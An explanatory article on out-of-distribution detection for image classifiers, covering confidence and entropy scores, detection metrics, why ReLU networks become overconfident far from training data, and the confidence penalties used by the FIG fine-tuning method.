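# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by penalising a classifier's confidence on generated samples

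## Background: classifiers, confidence and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Researchers study it mostly with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph of a house number, a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle still returns one of the ten labels and often gives that label a high probability. Nothing in the output shows that the label is meaningless. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should raise an alert and hand control to a human when it encounters something on the road that was absent from its training data.

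One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to generate unfamiliar samples, train the classifier to give them low confidence, and then flag any new input that also gets low confidence. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2021) proposes one such method, FIG, short for "fine-tuning discriminators by implicit generators".

### Logits, softmax, confidence and entropy

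A classifier for C classes takes an input x and computes C real numbers, f_1(x) to f_C(x), one for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A larger logit favours its class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))]

The probabilities p(y | x) that the classifier assigns to the classes are all positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the average log p(y | x) of the correct class over the training examples. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

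Confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Shannon entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H(x) = −[p(1 | x) log p(1 | x) + … + p(C | x) log p(C | x)]

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and log C when the C classes share it equally.

Suppose there are three classes and the logits are 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Confidence is 0.867. Entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.44, against a maximum of log 3, or 1.10. With logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, the ranking of the classes is the same, but confidence drops to 0.51 and entropy rises to 1.02. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 14, 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 0.

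Zhao and colleagues call the classifier a "discriminator", which is why that word appears in FIG's full name. The word has a different meaning in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where two networks train against each other to produce realistic samples. A GAN's discriminator predicts whether a sample is real or generated and does not assign object classes.

### Detection as a threshold on a score

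An OOD detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. It treats inputs that score above the threshold as in-distribution (ID), meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and flags the rest. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, measured as its maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. This score needs no OOD data and no second network, and *TriScore* (2026) still describes it as widely used.

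The baseline works better than one would expect from the raw probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, which is absurd as an estimate of the chance of being right. Yet when they compared digits with noise images, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. Inflated scores do not matter much for detection, which only requires familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones.

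However, a classifier can be almost as confident on an unfamiliar image as on a familiar one. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows an example in which a classifier of animals and vehicles gave a confidence of 0.99 to a picture of a house number and 1.0 to a picture from its own domain. A threshold between those two values would separate this pair, but it would also reject every familiar image with a confidence of 0.99 or less.

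### What counts as out of distribution

Read literally, "a different distribution" covers almost any change in the data. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where inputs belong to new classes, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the appearance of the inputs changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle but has no bicycle class, and covariate shift with a system that must recognise familiar objects at night.

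OOD detection is mainly concerned with objects from classes missing from the training data, such as a bicycle shown to a classifier that was never trained on bicycles. When a familiar object is photographed at night, researchers usually want the classifier to label it correctly anyway, so they measure accuracy under shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that reruns about forty detection methods under common rules, therefore counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. This is a convention, and Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical imaging, a hospital may prefer a system that rejects anything unlike its training scans, whatever the class.

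Adversarial examples are a separate problem. They are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to cause a wrong answer. Their true class is normally still one of the classifier's classes, so Yang and colleagues treat them as a kind of covariate shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel left detecting them to separate work.

Several related fields study nearly the same task as OOD detection under other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that these fields developed in isolation. The closest to OOD detection is open-set recognition, which also requires a classifier to label inputs from known classes correctly and detect inputs from unknown ones. Its benchmarks usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas OOD benchmarks take the unknown inputs from other datasets.

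### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of ID inputs the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts, as the threshold moves. The area is the probability that a random ID input receives a higher score than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

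With only a few inputs, one can compute AUROC by hand by counting the ID–OOD pairs in which the ID input has the higher confidence. Suppose three ID inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three OOD inputs have confidences of 0.97, 0.60 and 0.40. The 0.99 is higher than all three OOD confidences. The 0.95 and 0.80 are each higher than 0.60 and 0.40 but lower than 0.97. So 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of about 78%.

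AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only three ID inputs, an exact 95% is impossible, so the detector must accept all three, which puts the threshold just under 0.80. It then also accepts one of the three OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 33%.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. When Liu and colleagues tested the softmax baseline on a classifier of animals and vehicles, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, AUROC was a seemingly good 91.89%, but FPR95 was 48.49%, meaning that the detector accepted nearly half the house numbers as in-distribution. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are in practice, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

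Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same either way, but under their convention FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it detects 95% of OOD inputs. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an FPR95 of 48.17% for the softmax baseline beside an AUROC identical to Zhang and colleagues', so that figure probably follows their convention and measures ID inputs wrongly flagged rather than OOD inputs missed.

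### Near and far

The difficulty of detection depends heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. Three image datasets are used very often. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of the same size in a hundred other classes, including flowers, fish and household devices. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street-view photographs.

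For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-100 are near OOD. Both datasets show single objects in a similar style, and Zhang and colleagues point out that both come from the same larger set, so they differ mainly in their classes. SVHN is far OOD because its digits differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in both meaning and low-level image statistics. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

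Near out-of-distribution detection is difficult for people too. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tried to pick out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture with CIFAR-100 themselves. They estimate their own AUROC at 96% and do not claim that this is the best a human could do.

"Near" and "far" describe the content and style of OOD images. Near images are usually harder to detect, but not always. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the softmax baseline, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUROC of 88.03% on near OOD images and 90.73% on far ones. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average was higher on near images (80.27%) than on far ones (77.76%).

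### Rescoring a finished classifier

If confidence is an imperfect score, an obvious move is to compute a better one from the same classifier. Methods of this kind are called post-hoc, and they leave the network's parameters, and therefore its accuracy, untouched. Three of them serve as standard comparisons:

- ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a constant before softmax and nudges each input slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, a nudge that tends to help ID images more than OOD ones.
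- The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the training features.
- The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax throws away (4, 2, 0 and 14, 12, 10 no longer look the same).

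All three papers report large gains. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the share of cropped Tiny ImageNet images wrongly accepted as in-distribution from 34.7% to 4.3%. The Mahalanobis score raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 89.88% to 93.92% in its simplest form, and to 99.14% with refinements. The energy score lowered average FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.04% to 33.01%.

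The gains look much less secure in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which gave these AUROC values:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 79.90 | 79.28 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 58.69 | 69.39 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 |

On near OOD images for CIFAR-10, none of the three beats plain confidence. This is not a strict replication, because the networks, test images and tuning differ from those in the original papers. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings with 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset on which they then tested it, while Zhang and colleagues tuned every method on images whose classes did not appear in the test. A user who does not know what OOD inputs to expect is in the same position as Zhang and colleagues. Results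 also depend on whether the OOD images are near or far. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that, for CIFAR-10 detectors, performance on CIFAR-100 (near) was lower than on SVHN (far), by 10.6% with ODIN and 10.9% with the Mahalanobis score.

### Changing the classifier

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) describe a more basic limit of rescoring in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. A score computed from a finished classifier can only be as good as the separation between ID and OOD inputs that training happened to produce, and ordinary training uses only ID examples, so it does nothing to hold confidence down elsewhere. They therefore added a training term that pushes the class probabilities on outliers (real or generated stand-ins for OOD inputs) towards uniform. Zhao and colleagues criticise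 rescoring on similar grounds and class FIG as a "confidence enhancement" method, meaning one that retrains or fine-tunes the classifier. The two approaches can be combined, since ODIN or the Mahalanobis score can also run on a fine-tuned classifier.

The remedy, as FIG carries it out, has four steps:

1. Find inputs on which the classifier is wrongly confident. FIG generates them by means of an energy function, a formula built from the classifier's own logits that assigns lower numbers to more probable samples.
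2. Penalise that confidence. Fine-tuning continues on the ordinary training data, with an added term that rewards high entropy on the generated samples.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, because the updated classifier will have different weak spots, until the generator rarely finds a confident answer.
4. Apply a threshold to the confidence of new inputs, exactly as in the softmax baseline.

In the worked example, one OOD input with a confidence of 0.97 caused the errors. If fine-tuning lowered that confidence to 0.70 and left the three ID confidences unchanged, all nine pairs would be in the right order and FPR95 would fall to zero.

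## Why classifiers are confident on inputs unlike their training data

The training described above minimises a loss called cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x) over the training examples. An example whose correct class gets probability 0.9 contributes 0.105 to the loss, compared with 0.010 at probability 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. The loss continues to fall as confidence grows, even once every prediction is right, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits. Because the loss covers only training examples, the network can give an unfamiliar input any probabilities without changing it.

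A trained classifier may make high-confidence predictions on some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which Zhao and colleagues call "distributional vulnerability". They attribute it mainly to the lack of OOD samples in training. This lack explains why confidence on OOD inputs could be high, but not why it is high so often.

In practice, classifiers are highly confident on inputs unlike their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured its average confidence. It was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on images of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. A classifier that cannot tell which of the ten classes an input belongs to should give 10%. Confidence was this high even though the network was trained with weight decay,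 a penalty on large parameters that is known to reduce overconfidence.

### The ReLU theorem

Hein and colleagues proved that high confidence far from the training data is almost unavoidable for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. For almost any input x, the network's confidence on αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows. The result also covers networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

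The proof has three steps.

1. **The network is affine in pieces.** A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, every layer just multiplies by a matrix and adds an offset, and so does the whole network: f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many on/off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Each region is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, and some of them extend to infinity.
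2. **A ray ends up in one region.** As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because a convex region that contains two points also contains everything between them. With finitely many regions to visit, at most once each, the ray must enter a last one and stay there.
3. **The steepest logit wins.** In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. This is a straight line in α with slope ⟨v_k, x⟩. Let k* be the class with the steepest slope. Its probability is

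p(k* | αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ + a_l − a_k*)),

with the sum running over the other classes l. Each ⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1.

Even a network with one input and two classes can be far more confident away from its training data than on it. Let the logits be f_A(x) = max(0, x) and f_B(x) = 3·max(0, x − 2), and suppose the training data for class A lie near x = 2 and those for class B near x = 4. At x = 2 the logits are 2 and 0, so softmax gives class A a probability of 0.88. At x = 4 they are 4 and 6, so class B gets 0.88. Beyond x = 2 the slopes are 1 and 3, so B's logit minus A's is 2x − 6, which keeps growing with x. At x = 10, well outside the training data, the difference is 14 and the network assigns class B a probability of 0.999999.

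To the left of zero, the same network's logits and slopes are all zero, so its confidence stays at 0.5. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If two classes share the steepest slope, the gap between them stops growing and confidence levels off. Different rows can also tie along particular directions, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input rather than every input. Hein and colleagues regard the condition as very weak. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that such ties are highly unlikely in every outer region, since nothing in training enforces them. They add that entropy therefore tends to zero far from the data, so a threshold on entropy fails along with a threshold on confidence.

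Temperature scaling, which ODIN uses to divide the logits by a constant T, doesn't help. With T = 10 in the example, confidence drops to 0.80 at x = 10, but it also drops to 0.55 at the training point x = 4, so any threshold that accepts the training point still accepts x = 10. The scaled logit also still grows linearly with x, so confidence still tends to 1, but at larger values of x. Hein and colleagues make the same point about ODIN.

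### What happens inside the image box

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

They therefore took 10,000 uniform random noise images for each network and searched for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 by which each image had to be scaled for the network to reach 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled noise to the valid pixel range and counted how often confidence exceeded 95%. They tested ordinary networks and networks also trained to be unconfident on noise. MNIST, in the first row, is a set of handwritten digits.

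| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, noise-trained | Over 95% after clipping, ordinary | Over 95% after clipping, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

I think the clipped results matter more than the factors.

Ordinary networks were confident on nearly all the clipped images, so restricting inputs to the box does little to prevent overconfidence. A noise image scaled by 8.1 and clipped has about 88% of its colour values at the maximum, which makes it almost white with dark specks, unlike anything in CIFAR-10. Training on noise removed most of this overconfidence inside the box, but only half of it for SVHN. Its effect outside the box was uneven. The median scaling factor for CIFAR-100 did not change, and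 the MNIST factor, though very large, is still finite, as the theorem implies.

Classifiers can also become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards one constant output. For a classifier, this output is roughly the frequency of each class in the training set, which usually has high entropy and therefore means low confidence. They saw the trend across eight datasets, in both convolutional networks and transformers. They suggest that it happens because unfamiliar inputs produce smaller internal features, so the network's bias terms largely determine the output.

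The two results are compatible. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly altered or replaced images without making them larger. The trend they found is also in averages over whole datasets, most of which show known classes in an unfamiliar style, and they report exceptions such as adversarial inputs. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is arguably another exception, since its average confidence was higher on noise (82.5%) than on CIFAR-100 images (76.4%). Confidence often falls as inputs get further from the training data, which is why the softmax baseline works, but it is not guaranteed to fall.

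### Radial-basis networks

Some classifiers do come with a guarantee. In a radial-basis network, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the N training points:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training point all the bumps vanish, all the logits approach zero, and softmax returns nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest total difference in weights between any two classes. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/C whenever

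r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Cε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.16 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in two-class problems. ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on OOD data, while nonparametric Bayesian models gave probabilities around 0.5. The networks' average uncertainty on OOD data stayed low regardless of how many training points they had.

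Radial-basis networks rely on distances between inputs, but distance in pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted by a few pixels, can differ more in pixel values than two photographs of different things. Researchers therefore usually measure distance between features, the numbers that a network computes in its later layers, but this introduces a different source of overconfidence.

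### Feature collapse

Suppose two classes differ only in their first coordinate. A network that ignores the second coordinate can still separate them perfectly, but it gives the input (10, 500) the same features as (10, 0). If (10, 0) is a typical training example, (10, 500) gets the same confident prediction. This mapping of unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones is called feature collapse. It can happen at any distance from the training data, and no score computed from those features can distinguish the two inputs.

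van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show it in two dimensions. They trained a network on two round clusters and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squashed the plane almost onto a line, and a marked point from an empty area landed on top of one of the classes.

Their remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances between inputs, so that inputs which are far apart cannot end up with the same features. They tested this on networks whose last layer is a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain away from its training points. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, one such model had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint, about chance, and 95.9% with it. Another had 87.6% without it and 95.8% with it. All four versions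 classified CIFAR-10 with over 93% accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that a network's features still separate distant inputs. The constrained models also used a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Their proof that training encourages feature collapse relies on the Gaussian-process objective and does not carry over directly to softmax classifiers.

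Even where the features differ, confidence may not reflect the difference. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence is a single number, so at any point it responds, to first order, to only one direction in feature space. In one vision transformer, the other 767 of 768 directions have no first-order effect. The same is true of any smooth score, so the count alone does not show that confidence is a poor one. Stronger evidence comes from 385 tests, in 382 of which adding a distance measured in otherwise neglected directions matched or improved the ranking of right and wrong predictions. Those tests concern misclassified images rather than new classes.

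### Are the blind spots specific to each network?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that distributional vulnerability varies between classifiers. Different training data lead to different parameters, and different architectures represent the same data differently. If so, outliers chosen independently of the classifier will miss many of its confident mistakes, so it makes sense to derive the outliers from the classifier itself, as FIG does.

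They call this a speculation, and the argument for it is incomplete. Two different networks can still have similar blind spots. Networks trained on the same images share the same gaps in their data, and every ReLU network that meets the theorem's condition becomes confident far from the training data, although the predicted class and how quickly confidence rises vary. Zhao and colleagues test how much the blind spots overlap by moving generated samples between networks.

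### Newer architectures and pretrained models

Many current networks, including most transformers, replace ReLU with smooth units such as GELU, which the theorem does not cover. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small GELU networks to fit a parabola, and the outputs of 14 of 15 grew without bound on both sides. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows on the other, but these networks contained units facing each way, and on each side the units that grow there dominated the output.

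Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The proof assumes training with squared error rather than cross-entropy. Bounded logits can also still produce high confidence, since with two classes a gap of 7 between the logits gives 99.9%.

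Large-scale pretraining seems to have changed confidence on familiar images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested recent models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time, and its confidence and accuracy differed by about 9 percentage points on average. Corrupted or unusual images still raised confidence relative to accuracy in every architecture, though less in the newer ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical images, the older pattern, in which calibration worsens as errors increase, appeared to return. They attributed the robustness to pretraining on similar data rather than to architecture. All these images belonged to known classes, so the study does not show how confident the models are on images from new classes.

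The best recent evidence on new classes comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detection scores on eight classifiers, most of them pretrained on larger datasets. Even the best combination accepted 64.4% of these images (its FPR95). The images are hard by construction, since human labellers had already mislabelled them. On photographs of plants from outside ImageNet's classes, one of the same classifiers accepted only 1.2%.

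These failures need not come from feature collapse. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written class names. The best model accepted 71.8% of the images of unfamiliar objects when it had only the 1,000 ImageNet names. That fell to 6.0% when the researchers added the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, which no real detector would have. The model's features therefore distinguished most of the new objects from the old classes, but scores based only on the old classes did not.

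## The penalty placed on generated samples

To hold down confidence on unfamiliar inputs, the remedy adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss, so that training minimises

L = average over ID examples of [−log p(y | x)] + β × average over outliers of R(x).

R(x) is the penalty on an outlier x, and β is the penalty's weight. The outliers need no labels, and the formula for R is the same whether they are real or generated.

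### Four penalties

In the formulas below, p_k is short for p(k | x).

**KL divergence from uniform.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lee and colleagues apply it to the uniform distribution U and the classifier's output:

R = KL(U ‖ p) = −log C − (1/C)(log p_1 + … + log p_C)

The penalty is zero when the classes share the probability equally, and it grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) leave out the constant −log C, which doesn't affect training. They use a β of 0.5 for images and 1 for text. When some classes are much more common than others, they suggest using the class frequencies as the target instead of a uniform distribution, though the uniform distribution worked well enough on their datasets.

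FIG uses negative entropy as its penalty, R = −H(x), which equals KL(p ‖ U) − log C. So FIG also penalises a KL divergence from uniform, but with the two distributions swapped. The swap limits how large the penalty can get, because entropy cannot be negative. Zhao and colleagues average the penalty over the generated samples and add it without a separate weight, so β is 1. Their setting K only controls how many samples FIG generates.

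**Maximum log-confidence.** Hein and colleagues penalise the logarithm of the confidence, R = max_k log p_k, with β = 1. In a stricter version, they replace R at a noise image with its largest value among all images whose pixels differ from that image by at most 0.3, so confidence has to be low throughout that neighbourhood.

**Energy margin.** Liu and colleagues penalise the energy E(x) = −log[exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))], which should be low for ID inputs and high for outliers. They use two squared hinge terms, which are zero on the correct side of a margin and grow with the square of the distance on the wrong side:

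- on ID examples, max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
- on outliers, max(0, m_out − E(x))²

For CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. (The paper's main text swaps the candidate values for the two margins, but its appendix lists them correctly.) An ID image with an energy of −20 therefore receives a penalty of 3² = 9, and an outlier with an energy of −15 receives a penalty of 10² = 100. A weight of 0.1 reduces these to 0.9 and 10.

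The energy penalty doesn't directly lower confidence. Suppose an outlier has one logit of 4 and nine logits of −6. Its energy is about −4, which is above m_out, so its penalty is zero, even though the classifier's confidence is 0.9996. A classifier trained this way needs a threshold on energy rather than on confidence.

Liu and colleagues compared their loss with the uniform target of Hendrycks and colleagues, using the same outliers and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 3.32% with the energy margin and 8.53% with the uniform target; on CIFAR-100, it was 47.55% and 58.10%, respectively. But they fine-tuned each model only once, and the two detectors used different scores. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained several such methods in exactly the same way and found that they performed similarly. Much of the energy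 margin's advantage may therefore come from the details of training.

### How hard each penalty pushes

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each parameter against the loss's slope. A penalty on the class probabilities affects the parameters only through the logits, so its slope with respect to the logits shows how strongly it changes them.

For KL from uniform, substitute log p_k = f_k − log Σ_j exp(f_j) into the formula:

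KL(U ‖ p) = log Σ_j exp(f_j) − (1/C) Σ_j f_j − log C

The derivative of the first term with respect to f_k is p_k, and that of the second is −1/C. So

∂KL(U ‖ p)/∂f_k = p_k − 1/C.

For negative entropy, we need the derivative of softmax, which is ∂p_j/∂f_k = p_j(δ_jk − p_k), where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The derivative of p_j log p_j with respect to p_j is log p_j + 1. Summing over the classes gives

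∂(−H)/∂f_k = p_k(log p_k + 1) − p_k Σ_j p_j(log p_j + 1) = p_k(log p_k + H).

If a classifier with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest equally, each of the other nine gets about 0.00011. The KL gradient on the top logit is then 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.90. The entropy H is 0.0101 and log 0.999 is −0.0010, so the entropy gradient on the same logit is 0.999 × (0.0101 − 0.0010), or about 0.009, which is roughly a hundredth of the KL gradient.

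The same calculation at other levels of confidence gives these gradients on the top logit:

| Top probability | KL from uniform | Negative entropy | Maximum log-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

The entropy penalty is slightly stronger than KL up to a top probability p of about 0.73. Above that it weakens, and it is weakest where the classifier is most wrongly confident. When the other classes share the remaining probability equally, the entropy gradient on the top logit is p(1 − p) times the gap between the top logit and the rest. The gap grows with confidence, but 1 − p shrinks much faster.

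This matters for FIG because it deliberately looks for samples with confident predictions. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, noticed the problem in a similar method. They train their generator with KL(p ‖ U) but use KL(U ‖ p) for the classifier because it "supplies stronger gradients". FIG's penalty still pushes in the right direction, but it acts slowly until confidence starts to fall. If one moved the logits directly with a step size of 1, the first step would shrink the gap of 9.1 in the example by 1.0 under KL(U ‖ p) and by 0.01 under the entropy penalty.

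The gradient of maximum log-confidence fades even faster. It is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with the sign reversed and the predicted class treated as the correct label. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient on an example that the classifier already gets right with high confidence, so this penalty has almost no gradient on a sample that the classifier is confident about. Even so, Hein and colleagues' training on noise removed most of the overconfidence on noise images for CIFAR-10, probably because they applied the penalty from the start of training, before the network had become confident on noise. FIG starts from a finished classifier, so a weak gradient is more of a handicap.

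The energy margin does not have this weakness. For an outlier whose energy E is below m_out, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the logit f_k is 2(m_out − E)p_k. With an energy of −15 and a top probability of 0.999, the gradient on the top logit is about 20, or about 2 after multiplying by the weight of 0.1.

### When a penalised sample is in-distribution

A generator can also produce samples that belong to the training distribution, and the penalty then lowers the classifier's confidence where it should be high. Zhao and colleagues accept that some of FIG's samples will be in-distribution (ID), because ID images also get confident predictions. They point out that if every generated sample were ID, FIG's objective would become the confidence penalty from *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), which is known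 to improve generalisation.

The confidence penalty applies both terms to the training examples themselves:

L = average over ID examples of [−log p(y | x) − βH(x)]

Pereyra and colleagues used a confidence penalty to improve accuracy on new images of the known classes, not to detect OOD inputs. Putting all the probability on one class is often a symptom of overfitting, and the penalty discourages this. The penalty lowered test error from 1.28% to 1.17% on handwritten digits and from 7.04% to 6.77% on CIFAR-10.

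These results support FIG's penalty less than Zhao and colleagues suggest. On CIFAR-10, Pereyra and colleagues found a gain only without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, and FIG's training uses augmentation. Their best penalty weight on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, the smallest they tried, whereas FIG uses 1 (although 1 was best for digits). So a well-chosen confidence penalty need not hurt accuracy, but there is little reason to expect a gain in FIG's setting.

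How much confidence would familiar images lose? Suppose that the penalised samples follow the ID distribution exactly, that every image clearly belongs to one of ten classes, and that the classifier minimises its loss perfectly. Its confidence on these images would be:

| Weight β | KL from uniform | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

At a low weight, the entropy penalty does almost no damage on familiar images, because it barely changes confident predictions. This also makes it slow to correct mistakes.

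In all four cases the correct class stays on top, so accuracy doesn't change. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove a more general result for KL from uniform. Let r(x) be the probability that a training input at x is an ID example rather than an outlier, with the weight β taken into account. The output that minimises the expected loss is

p*(y | x) = r(x) p_ID(y | x) + (1 − r(x))/C,

where p_ID(y | x) is the true probability of class y for an ID input. Wherever r(x) is above zero, the classes keep their order. What shrinks is the margin between them. If the true probabilities of the two leading classes are 0.5 and 0.4, and r(x) is 0.2, the ideal output with ten classes is 0.18 and 0.16.

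A real network only approximates the ideal output, and an error of 0.02 is enough to reverse that order. An overlap between outliers and ID data is therefore fairly harmless when it is small or when the images in it are easy to classify. It is most likely to reduce accuracy when many outliers fall among ambiguous or rare images.

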